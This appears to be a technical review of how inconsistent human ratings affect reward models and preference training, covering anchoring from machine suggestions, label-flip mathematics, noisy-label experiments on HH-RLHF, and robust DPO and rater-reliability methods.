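To test whether translators relied on the program too much, they also replaced a few words in some translations with nonsense and left the nonsense unmarked. Assisted translators marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted translators. However, assisted translators scored the damaged version lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted translators. So the program's marks didn't stop translators from looking for other errors, but may have made their scores less sensitive to the errors they found.

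Zouhar and colleagues also point out that translators made as many changes at the end of the task as at the beginning. This makes it unlikely that they grew complacent, but they could have relied on the program too much from the start.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, ran the opposite test, adding false error marks to see whether professional translators would remove them. The translators revised the marks without knowing where they came from. Each false mark covered one or two random words that none of three earlier annotators had considered wrong, and was labeled a major error.

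| Source of the marks | Kept unchanged, Chinese to English | Kept unchanged, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Another translator | 61.9% | 67.3% |
| A program | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Random false marks | 12.8% | 24.8% |

Translators clearly used their judgement, but they kept more false marks than the researchers expected. The averages hide large differences between translators. The median translator kept 9% of the false marks for Chinese to English and 13.5% for English to German, while one kept 79%. Planting a few false marks is therefore an easy way to find raters who approve whatever they see.

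Raters in the first row could see the old marks, so their high consistency isn't a retest result. When experts in the study by Kocmi and colleagues marked the same translations again from scratch after two months, only 29% of the errors they marked overlapped with earlier ones. The translators and procedures were different, but much of the gap between 29% and more than 80% probably comes from seeing the old marks. Anyone measuring raters' consistency should hide their earlier answers from them.

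Revising still improved the marks. Riley and colleagues compared sets of marks that had no raters or starting marks in common, so a shared anchor couldn't produce agreement. Before revision, two sets agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another about 53% of the time for Chinese to English and 57% for English to German. When both sets were revisions of earlier human marks, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%. Much of the benefit seems to come from finding missed errors. Even translators who revised their own marks added 30 to 41 new ones for every 100 old ones.

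Suggestions are riskier when there is no definite error to find. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked online workers to label the themes in 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccines. Without suggestions, a majority of five workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. Among workers who saw the proposals, the figure was 81% to 87%, whether or not they knew the suggestions came from AI. All five workers agreed with 8% of the proposed labels without suggestions, and with 38% when the labels were already highlighted on screen.

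The suggestions changed the results as well as increasing agreement. Unassisted workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels that people had chosen after seeing its suggestions, with its score rising from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the influence may have been for the better, since nobody knows the correct label for every quotation, but a researcher could not tell from the higher agreement alone.

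### Long chatbot answers

Unlike a compressed image, a chatbot answer has no single setting that controls its quality. Shortening an answer may also make it less complete, and two raters could stop at different lengths for different reasons. The threshold experiments are therefore probably least informative about long answers, except in showing that people's stopping rules can vary.

The anchoring seen in the health surveys is more likely to carry over to starting scores. Respondents had to weigh several problems, such as pain and loss of mobility, and give a number with no obvious correct value. A rater who sees a proposed score of 80 for a long answer has much the same task. A slider between two answers should also work much as it did for robot movements, although videos of the movements were probably easier to take in than two pages of text.

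The results on machine marks seem the most relevant. Zouhar and colleagues used passages that averaged only 18 words. Searching a long answer for errors takes much more effort, so raters would have more to gain from good marks and more reason to accept bad ones. The translation studies are probably the better guide for factual errors, which raters can check. The labelling experiment is a closer match for qualities like tone or helpfulness, and its results are more worrying.

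None of these studies retested adjustments to long chatbot answers. Researchers could show raters the same answers twice with a proposed score, keeping the score the same for half of the answers and changing it by 40 points for the rest. The first half would show how repeatable ratings are when the starting score is fixed, and the second half would show how much of that repeatability comes from the starting score. If k is 0.7 and the noise is 10 points, the change would move the ratings by 12 points on average. With 25 answers in the second half, the standard error would be about 2 points, so anchoring would be easy to detect even in a single rater.

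## What a reward model does with inconsistent labels

Developers rarely collect more than one label for a pair of answers, so a reward model can't average out noise pair by pair and has to average over similar answers instead. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts these sparse labels with a public chatbot ranking in which each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

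Suppose a dataset contains ten pairs with the same kind of difference, a clear answer and a rambling one, and raters chose the clear answer eight times. Training minimises the sum of −log σ(gap) over the recorded choices, where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The sum is smallest when the clear answer scores 1.39 higher than the rambling one, because σ(1.39) is about 80%, the share of choices the clear answer won. The two inconsistent labels make this difference smaller, but the clear answer still scores higher.

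The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that raters often reverse close choices and rarely reverse clear ones. This noise sets the scale of the scores. If the true values of two answers are 4 points apart, a rater whose impressions vary by 5 points chooses the better answer 71% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.92. A rater whose impressions vary by 10 points chooses it 61% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.45.

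Whether the scale matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so halving every score changes nothing. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. In reinforcement learning, though, developers weigh the scores against a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal result multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 2.5 if its lead is 0.92, but by only 1.6 if its lead is 0.45. Noisier raters therefore produce a model that shifts less toward the higher-scoring answers, unless the developer lowers the penalty.

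### Flips at a constant rate

Some errors are just as likely on obvious pairs as on close ones, such as clicking the wrong button. Suppose a rater would choose A with probability σ(gap), but an error reverses the recorded label with probability ε. Then

P(A recorded as the winner) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(gap)

These reversals come on top of the randomness that the Bradley–Terry model allows for. If raters would choose A 90% of the time and ε is 0.2, A wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%, of the recorded comparisons. The learned gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05:

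| True preference for A | True gap | Recorded preference | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

A stays ahead in every row, as it would for any ε below one half. But large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so the flips change the relative sizes of the gaps as well as their scale. No gap can exceed 1.39, however much better A is. If raters prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time each, then under the Bradley–Terry model they would prefer A to C 99% of the time. After the flips, the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to 2.09, while direct comparisons of A and C give a gap of 1.34. No set of scores fits both, and with equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit is a gap of 0.82 per step.

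The flips also make the order harder to learn. For close pairs, they shrink the average tendency in the labels by a factor of 1 − 2ε without making the labels any less variable. A developer therefore needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is ahead:

| Share of labels flipped | Labels needed, relative to none flipped |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
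| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

### Different raters, same reward

Single labels can't show where the randomness comes from. In each of these three groups, A wins 80% of the comparisons, and a reward model would give A the same lead of 1.39:

| Group of raters | Same choice on a retest | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks A 80% of the time | 68% | 0% |
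| 80% always pick A, 20% always pick B | 100% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% have no preference and toss a coin | 80% | 40% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that this is a limit of the data, so a better training method wouldn't help. If two groups give the same single-label results, any test that uses only those labels will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. The three groups call for different decisions from a developer. In the first, A is the better answer for everyone and the labels favouring B are noise. In the second, a fifth of users would always be happier with B, so a developer might want to personalise the answers. In the third, 40% of users wouldn't mind either answer.

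Repeat labels from the same raters distinguish the first two groups. In all three groups, two different raters disagree 32% of the time. A rater disagrees with their own earlier choice 32% of the time in the first group, never in the second and 20% of the time in the third. Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two rates measures exactly how much raters' lasting preferences vary. This difference is 0 points in the first group, 32 in the second and 12 in the third. The proof assumes that raters don't remember their first answers. If they do, their lasting preferences will seem to vary more than they really do.

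Collecting labels from several raters doesn't separate differences in taste from inconsistency within each rater. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with four labels per pair, even after setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences. But four raters with identical preferences would fail to agree unanimously on about 40% of pairs if each independently flipped 12% of their labels at random. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in taste or unclear questions, but the 39% figure alone doesn't establish that.

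### When noise becomes bias

A reward model can average out label flips that are equally likely in both directions among similar pairs, but if the flips follow a pattern, the model learns that pattern along with the preferences.

Suppose raters who read carefully would choose the better answer 90% of the time, whatever its length. When they skim, long answers impress them, which flips 10% of labels when the better answer is longer and 30% when it is shorter. The better answer then wins 82% and 66% of comparisons, respectively, which correspond to score gaps of 1.52 and 0.66 in log-odds. A model that scores quality and length separately can fit both figures with a lead of 1.09 for quality and a bonus of 0.43 for length. No rater meant to reward length, and collecting ten times as many labels in the same way would only estimate the bonus more precisely.

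Flips that depend on difficulty cause another problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts tend to produce more disagreement, while many correction methods assume a uniform error rate. If errors flip 40% of labels on technical questions and 5% on casual chat, a true preference of 90% gives a reward gap of 0.32 for the technical answers and 1.82 for the chat. The order is right in both, but training with a penalty weight of 1 would multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about six for chat and only 1.4 for technical questions, so the model would improve most where raters found the job easiest.

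Raters' consistency can also vary with their preferences. Suppose half the raters prefer short answers and choose against that preference 5% of the time, while the other half prefer long answers and choose against that preference 30% of the time. Short answers would win 62.5% of the comparisons even though opinion is evenly split, because raters who prefer long answers vote against their preference more often. If inconsistent raters were more lenient about harmful prompts, as Ghafouri and colleagues inferred from weak evidence, the reward model would be stricter than the raters as a group for the same reason.

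### Training on scores

Developers can also train a reward model to predict scalar ratings, usually by minimising the squared error. The model learns the average score of similar answers. Noise that averages zero makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, and the error from noise shrinks with more scores.

The error that session drift adds to an average score shrinks only as the number of sessions grows. Suppose raters score 100 answers of one kind, with 5 points of item noise and 3 points of drift. If they score all 100 in one session, the average will typically be off by 3 points, almost all of it from drift. Spreading the answers over 20 sessions reduces the error to 0.8 points. If one session contains mostly poems and the rater is in a severe mood that evening, the model could learn to give poems lower scores.

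Turning scores into pairs removes the drift when both scores come from the same session, but close scores often end up in the wrong order, just as direct choices between close answers do. A pair reversed this way gets the same kind of label as one where an answer won by 50 points. Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) by adding random noise to a reward model's scores before comparing them. Raising the share of reversed pairs from 20% to 40% took more than four times as much noise, because the close pairs flip first and the clear ones flip only when the noise is very large.

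Recording the strength of a preference doesn't solve the problem of inconsistent labels if training treats strength as certainty. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a margin that the developers of Llama 2 tried, which raises the required score gap by 3 when a rater calls an answer "significantly better". Suppose raters use that label for every pair of a certain kind, but 15% of the labels favor the wrong answer. Ordinary training would learn a gap of 1.73, which corresponds to the 85% of labels that are correct. With the margin, the gap would be about 4.5, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a preference of 99%.

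### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can measure the damage from inconsistent labels by reversing a known share of labels and retraining the model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) did this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 160,000 human choices between chatbot answers. Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels, then trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

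Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, but it reversed the model's preference on about 11% of those pairs. About 6% of all test pairs must therefore have changed from right to wrong, and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between training runs, but whatever their cause, they mostly cancel out in the accuracy figure.

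The average gap between the preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when Wu swapped 16% of the labels for the small model and 33% for the large one. The flip formula predicts halving in roughly this range, at 25% for nearly equal answers and 19% for answers with a 90% preference.

The scores also depended more on length as the noise increased. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. Wu swapped labels at random, so the swaps themselves didn't favour long answers. Random noise may therefore bias a reward model towards length, probably because length is easy to learn even from poor data, while subtler qualities need more correct labels than the noise left.

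Wu also swapped either the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the small model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after swapping the clear pairs. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs are far more damaging, and worries that people are least reliable on these pairs.

Wu's result overstates the danger from occasion noise, because reversing every selected close pair introduces a strong, systematic bias. A rater who can't decide between the two answers in such pairs reverses at most about half of the pairs, which removes information without teaching the model the opposite preference. Gao and colleagues compared label flips at a constant rate with two kinds of noise that fall mainly on close pairs, and found no significant difference in harm at the same overall noise rate.

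*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used label noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model. A large reward model labelled 300,000 pairs in place of human raters, and adding the noise changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on close pairs. Aouad and colleagues then trained smaller reward models on different amounts of this data and used them for best-of-N selection, with up to 8,192 answers per question.

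Without noise, the best improvement Aouad and colleagues could get grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. With a third of the labels changed, the same curve still fitted well, though slightly less tightly. They suggest that more data is needed before the noise averages out. They also prove that the curve keeps its form under this kind of noise, but the guaranteed improvement depends on how large the noise is compared with the differences in quality, so noise can still affect performance.

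Sun and colleagues varied the label error rate from 5% to 38%, again with more errors on close pairs, and selected the best of 500 answers. Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, simpler models that classified each answer separately as a winner or loser lost less of their advantage.

### How noisy the original labels are

Experiments that add noise to human labels start with labels that are already noisy. In Wu's study, 50 people chose between answers from HH-RLHF and agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Wu also reports that the dataset's researchers and its raters agreed 63% of the time. If the two groups had the same preferences and were equally inconsistent, 63% agreement would correspond to a flip rate of about 25%. Differences in taste must account for some of the disagreement, so the true flip rate is probably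 lower.

Suppose 25% of the labels are already wrong. Swapping a random 10% of all the labels raises the error rate only to 30%, because some swaps correct existing errors. Swapping 30% raises it to 40%. "10% corruption" in such an experiment therefore adds a little noise to labels that are already very noisy, and the result doesn't show what happens when clean labels become 10% noisy.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%. If all of that noise were random errors, a perfect judge of the answers would match only 61% of the labels. Wu's small model matched more than 61% after training on the original labels. So either the estimate is too high, or many of the supposed errors follow a pattern that the model learned.

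*RLTHF* (2025) reports a more direct sign of errors. It used a model to find labels that the model disagreed with and reversed them, which changed 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of a dataset of summaries. On both datasets, language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) did better with the reversed labels than with the originals. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled, but they may also have removed the preferences of raters with unusual tastes.

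### Steady accuracy, worse answers

Two studies from 2024 seem to contradict each other on how much noise matters. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and called all four "extremely noise invariant", because accuracy held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. Gao and colleagues concluded that alignment can be highly sensitive to noise. In their study, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate by as much as 30 points.

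The studies differ mainly in what they measured. Shen and colleagues counted how often a reward model ranked the right answer first. As the flip formula shows, flips at a constant rate shrink gaps long before they reverse them, and the predicted probabilities in this study did move towards 50% as the noise increased. Gao and colleagues measured whether a language model wrote better answers after DPO training than before. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because it is a step removed from the quality of the model that developers want.

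Accuracy was also less steady than it appears. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. But guessing gives 50%, so if a model's best accuracy were 65%, keeping 79% of it would leave 51%, barely better than guessing. Errors in the test labels also make the measured fall in accuracy smaller than the true one. If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, a 10-point fall in true accuracy is measured as a 5-point fall.

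The two studies agree better on the noise level at which performance starts to fall sharply. Gao and colleagues found that below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. We would expect roughly this pattern, because the number of labels needed rises from 1.6 times the noise-free number at 10% noise to 6.3 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%. Even at 45%, the trained model still beat the original more than half the time, so a large dataset with very noisy labels can be better than no training.

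However, beating the original model is an easy test. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO on partly flipped labels with DPO on clean ones, so a 50% win rate would mean no loss. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. A model trained on noisy labels can therefore beat the original model and still be much worse than one trained on clean labels.

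Wu's best-of-N test is consistent with this. For each of 200 questions, Wu generated 64 answers, used each noisy reward model to select the one it scored highest, and scored that answer with the model trained on the original labels. The improvement shrank as the noise increased and vanished at 50%. But every reward model's own scores rose as the number of answers increased. This happens even if the scores are meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 8. Developers who watch only those scores would therefore see steady progress. The test can't reveal errors shared by all the models, because the model used for the final scoring was trained on the same human labels.

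Flips that follow a pattern may also lower accuracy more than random ones do. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studies flips whose probability depends on features of the pair, such as length, and reports that accuracy falls sharply as the flips increase. Ordinary DPO is among the methods that lose the most accuracy. The paper measures the accuracy of the trained language models, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of Shen and colleagues.

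Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't use a reward model, so errors are not averaged out over similar cases. If the answer key for a maths problem is wrong, training rewards the wrong answer every time the model gives it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of such errors, and error rates of 20% to 30% already caused a measurable loss of accuracy.

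### How accurate a reward model can be

Inconsistent raters limit how well any model can predict their labels. The best a model can do is always predict the usual answer, so its accuracy ceiling is 100% minus the raters' average flip rate. Retest agreement gives a range for the flip rate, and therefore a range for the ceiling. For the "much better" preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, retest agreement was 73.9%, which puts the ceiling between 73.9% and 84.6%. It is highest if all pairs are equally hard. The study's model reached 72.8%, while always choosing the answer written without personal information would have scored 55.0%. The model covered 94% of the distance from that baseline to the low end of the ceiling, but 60% of the distance to the high end.

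If the high end is right and the test labels have a flip rate of 15.4%, the flip formula implies that the model predicts people's usual answers with 83% accuracy, compared with the observed 72.8%. Some of its apparent mistakes would then be cases where the person gave an unusual answer.

Both ends of the range are very uncertain, because the 73.9% comes from 46 comparisons by ten people. Agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%, which would put the ceiling between 60% and 91%. The model's accuracy, measured on 291 pairs, also has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

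The ceiling probably looks lower than it is because the study counted later ties as changes, while the model never had to predict a tie. If six of the 12 changes were ties, people repeated 34 of the other 40 choices, or 85%, and the ceiling would be between 85% and 92%.

The conversion from retest agreement also assumes that the first and second answers are equally reliable. They may not be here, because the researchers selected pairs by the strength of the first answer, and strong answers are less likely to differ from the rater's usual answer. If 10% of the first answers and 20% of the second differed from the usual one, agreement would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. A model that always predicted the usual answer would match 90% of the first answers, but the conversion would give 84.6%.

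This model's ceiling is also lower because the researchers tested it on people whose choices it hadn't trained on, so it couldn't learn their individual tastes. In the group where 80% of raters always pick A and 20% always pick B, retest agreement is 100%, but a model without information about individual raters can be right at most 80% of the time. A retest can't show how much accuracy the memory study's model lost this way.

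## Training methods and repeat labels that allow for inconsistency

Developers who know that their labels are inconsistent can adjust the training, discard some labels or pay for more. Adjusting the training is the cheapest option, and researchers have proposed many methods for it. They usually test these methods by flipping labels themselves, so that they know which labels are wrong. These tests show how well a method handles the chosen flips, which may not resemble the mistakes people make.

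### Correcting for a known flip rate

If errors reverse 20% of the labels, a 90% preference for A is recorded as 74%, and the learned gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe two losses for a developer who knows the flip rate ε. If ℓ(gap) = −log σ(gap) is the ordinary loss for a recorded choice, they are

conservative loss = (1 − ε) × ℓ(gap) + ε × ℓ(−gap)

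robust loss = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(gap) − ε × ℓ(−gap)] / (1 − 2ε)

The conservative loss is a form of label smoothing. With ε at 0.2, it treats each label as 80% of a vote for the recorded winner and 20% of a vote for the loser. This keeps the model from assigning a very high probability to any single label, but it doesn't correct for flipped labels. The labels in the example already favour A only 74% of the time. Smoothing lowers that to 64%, which shrinks the learned gap further, to 0.59.

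The robust loss subtracts the loss on the reversed label instead of adding it. On average, this exactly cancels the effect of the flips, and the model learns the full gap of 2.20. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with this loss, flips multiply the upper bound on the model's error by 1/(1 − 2ε). However, the loss on a single label keeps falling without limit as the gap grows, so a large model can assign a probability close to 1 to every recorded choice, including the wrong ones.

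*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* tests these losses on about 20,000 comparisons with simulated flips. The table gives each model's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The conservative and robust versions received the true flip rate, which a developer would normally have to estimate.

| Training method | None flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
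| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction, as the example suggests it would. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO estimate how much to trust each pair's label separately. RW-DPO calculates the chance of seeing the recorded label as w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the recorded choice and w is the weight for that label. The method treats the label as correct when w is 1, ignores it when w is 0.5 and reverses it when w is 0.

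Both methods beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were flipped, so part of their advantage does not come from handling the added flips. The share of PLC-DPO's corrections made on flipped pairs was no higher than chance would predict. For RW-DPO that share was 26% to 51%, well above chance, yet the two methods had about the same win rates. Finding the wrong labels therefore seems to have contributed little to their advantage.

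There is also a limit on how accurately any method can detect flipped labels. Even if the true gap is known, when a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best guess from that label alone about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|gap|)). This is 10% for a gap of 2.20 and 50% for a tie. Occasion noise falls mostly on close pairs, where flips are hardest to detect.

In a separate simulation with known preferences, the robust loss, which applies a constant correction, reduced the overall error in the learned preferences from 0.63 to 0.41. The error in their direction (the relative importance of different features) stayed at 0.38, so the correction mainly restored the scale of the scores. That can help in reinforcement learning, where scale matters, but not in best-of-N selection.

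Real labels can also violate the assumption that fewer than half are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices contradicted the task reward 55% and 60% of the time in two datasets from a simulated robot hand. Random guessing would give 50%, so the raters may have been judging something other than the task reward.

### Using the strength of a preference

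When raters say how much better an answer is, developers can use that information in the loss. Three common methods rely on numbers that the developer picks by hand:

| Method | Loss | Numbers, from strongest to weakest preference |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(gap − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaling | −m × log σ(gap) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

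A margin exaggerates the learned gap when some of the strongest labels are wrong. Scaling doesn't, because it multiplies right and wrong labels alike, but it gives pairs with the strongest labels three times as much influence. This makes sense if strong preferences are more repeatable than slight ones. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) suggests that scaling is probably more robust to labelling errors than the other losses it considers. However, a wrong strong label also counts three times, so if the model correctly favours the other answer by 3 points, the loss for that label is 9.1 with scaling, 6.0 with a margin and 3.0 with neither.

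Soft labels limit the model's confidence, and a retest could replace the arbitrary label probability p with a measured one. The natural value for p is the chance that the rater would make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, this chance was 74% for "much better" and 59% for "slightly better", although ties may have lowered both figures. But soft labels have the same drawback as label smoothing, because the recorded choices already include the rater's inconsistency and softening them shrinks the gaps between reward scores a second time.

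Afsharrad and colleagues avoid hand-picked numbers by learning the thresholds between strength levels. The probability of a level is σ(upper threshold − reward gap) − σ(lower threshold − reward gap). They trained three base models on two datasets of human strength labels, without adding noise. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the version with symmetric thresholds averaged 0.785, compared with 0.768 for scaling, 0.754 for margins and 0.738 for soft labels. It came first in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so the advantage isn't dependable.

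In another simulation, raters misjudged the strength of their preferences by one level. Even when this affected every label, the RewardBench score stayed close to its original value. Learned thresholds can probably adjust for a lasting change in what a rater means by "much better", but they can't correct the label when a rater chooses the wrong answer.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) presents a method that learns margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. It reports that the method is robust to simulated flips of those judgements, with most flips occurring between preferences of similar strength.

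### Estimating each rater's reliability

A single flip rate for everyone is unrealistic if some raters are more careful than others. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each rater their own:

P(rater records A over B) = η × σ(gap) + (1 − η) × σ(−gap)

η is 1 for a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model, 0.5 for one who tosses a coin and 0 for one who reverses every answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) compares this with a model that multiplies the gap by a trust factor β, so the chance is σ(β × gap).

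The two models describe different kinds of carelessness. With η at 0.8, a rater chooses the better answer at most 80% of the time, however obvious the choice is, which fits errors such as misclicks. With β at 0.5, a rater chooses the better answer 62% of the time when the gap between the answers is 1, but 91% of the time when it is 4.6. This fits someone whose impressions vary a lot, as in Thurstone's theory.

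Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, tested reliability models on real crowd labels with known answers. Workers judged which of two faces was older or which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2% for faces and from 68.0% to 70.0% for passages. The gain for faces may have been tiny because the dataset's organisers had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, who made up as much as 44% of the workforce, the plain Bradley–Terry model lost much more accuracy than the reliability models.

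Reliability estimates need enough labels from each rater. In simulations, accuracy fell when the same number of comparisons was spread across more workers, and it fell faster for Crowd-BT than for Shejole and colleagues' own method. A standard remedy is to pull each rater's estimate towards the group average, and *PEBS* (2026) does this for how raters use the scoring scale. If raters' typical scores have a standard deviation of 5, and a rater's single scores have a standard deviation of 10 around their typical score, the ideal estimate gives the rater's own average half the weight after 4 scores and 90% after 36.

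Unlike judgments about faces, preferences between chatbot responses often have no correct answer. If most raters prefer long responses and one consistently prefers short ones, Crowd-BT can give that rater an η below 0.5 and count their votes for short responses as evidence for long ones, even though a retest would show that the rater was consistent.

### Response time

People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better. The drift-diffusion model explains this by assuming that evidence builds up, with random variation, until it reaches a threshold for one option. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version. If r is the difference in value and the threshold is 1, then

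P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average decision time = tanh(r) / r

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The choices barely change between the last two rows, but the decision time halves. Response times should therefore add the most information when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found. In this model, the difference in value equals the average choice, counted as +1 or −1, divided by the average time. Sawarni and colleagues used this relationship to build a loss that tolerates small errors in the predicted times. With it, they learned preferences between images more accurately than from choices alone, but they simulated both the choices and the times.

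In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ranked each rater's comparisons by speed, so that slow raters' times weren't compared with fast raters' times. With simulated times, the method matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% as much data. With human response times from MultiPref, it performed poorly. Raters in that dataset also gave reasons and judged several qualities, which may have obscured how long they spent on the choice itself.

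Kaufmann and colleagues tried other human signals in the same way. Stated strength of preference raised the score on a newer version of RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while agreement among four raters raised it by 3.0 points. But measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, and using the extra labels on new pairs might have helped more.

### Filtering raters and items

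Discarding unreliable raters also discards the useful information in their labels. For close pairs, a label with flip rate ε carries (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as a clean one. If a developer pools everyone's labels with equal weight, removing a small group of raters helps only when their 1 − 2ε is less than half that of the other raters. For example, if most raters flip 10% of their labels, removing the group helps only if its members flip more than 30%.

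For example, suppose 80 labels have a flip rate of 10%, which makes them worth 51 clean labels. The table shows the effect of keeping 20 more labels from worse raters:

| Flip rate of the other 20 labels | Clean labels that all 100 are worth |
|---|---|
| 20% | 58 |
| 30% | 52 |
| 40% | 46 |

Filtering is therefore useful against people who are nearly guessing, but wasteful against people who are only somewhat less consistent.

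Developers can also remove the items that raters disagree on most. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had pairs of students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers by scoring each answer and, at a separate time, by choosing between the two. Removing roughly a tenth of the items, those with the most disagreement, raised kappa from 0.48 to 0.70 for scores and from 0.43 to 0.72 for choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the remaining data is of high quality.

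That improvement is partly automatic, since removing disagreements always raises agreement. A better test is how often the scores and choices imply the same preference, and filtering raised this only from 60% to 62%. Only about a quarter of the items that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other, so many of the discarded items were probably not inherently unclear.

A model can do the filtering instead. *ROPO* (2024) discards suspect pairs because ordinary DPO gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model, which makes wrong labels especially harmful. A label has a weight of 0.88 if the model scores the rejected answer 2 points above the chosen one, and 0.12 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher. However, the filter could also remove correct labels from raters with unusual tastes.

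### Whether better noise models are enough

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer noise models, with terms for each rater and item, could account for any pattern in people's inconsistency. They reply that different kinds of response need different treatment. They would exclude or down-weight answers that reflect no preference, redesign questions whose wording changes the answer, and train on real preferences.

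Noise models can handle answers with no preference behind them quite well. In RW-DPO, a weight of 0.5 removes an answer the rater picked at random from the training altogether. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a similar technique, down-weighting, which multiplies each label's loss by a weight. However, single labels don't show whether raters are picking at random or disagreeing with each other. Both a richer model and a separate diagnostic need repeat labels to tell these cases apart.

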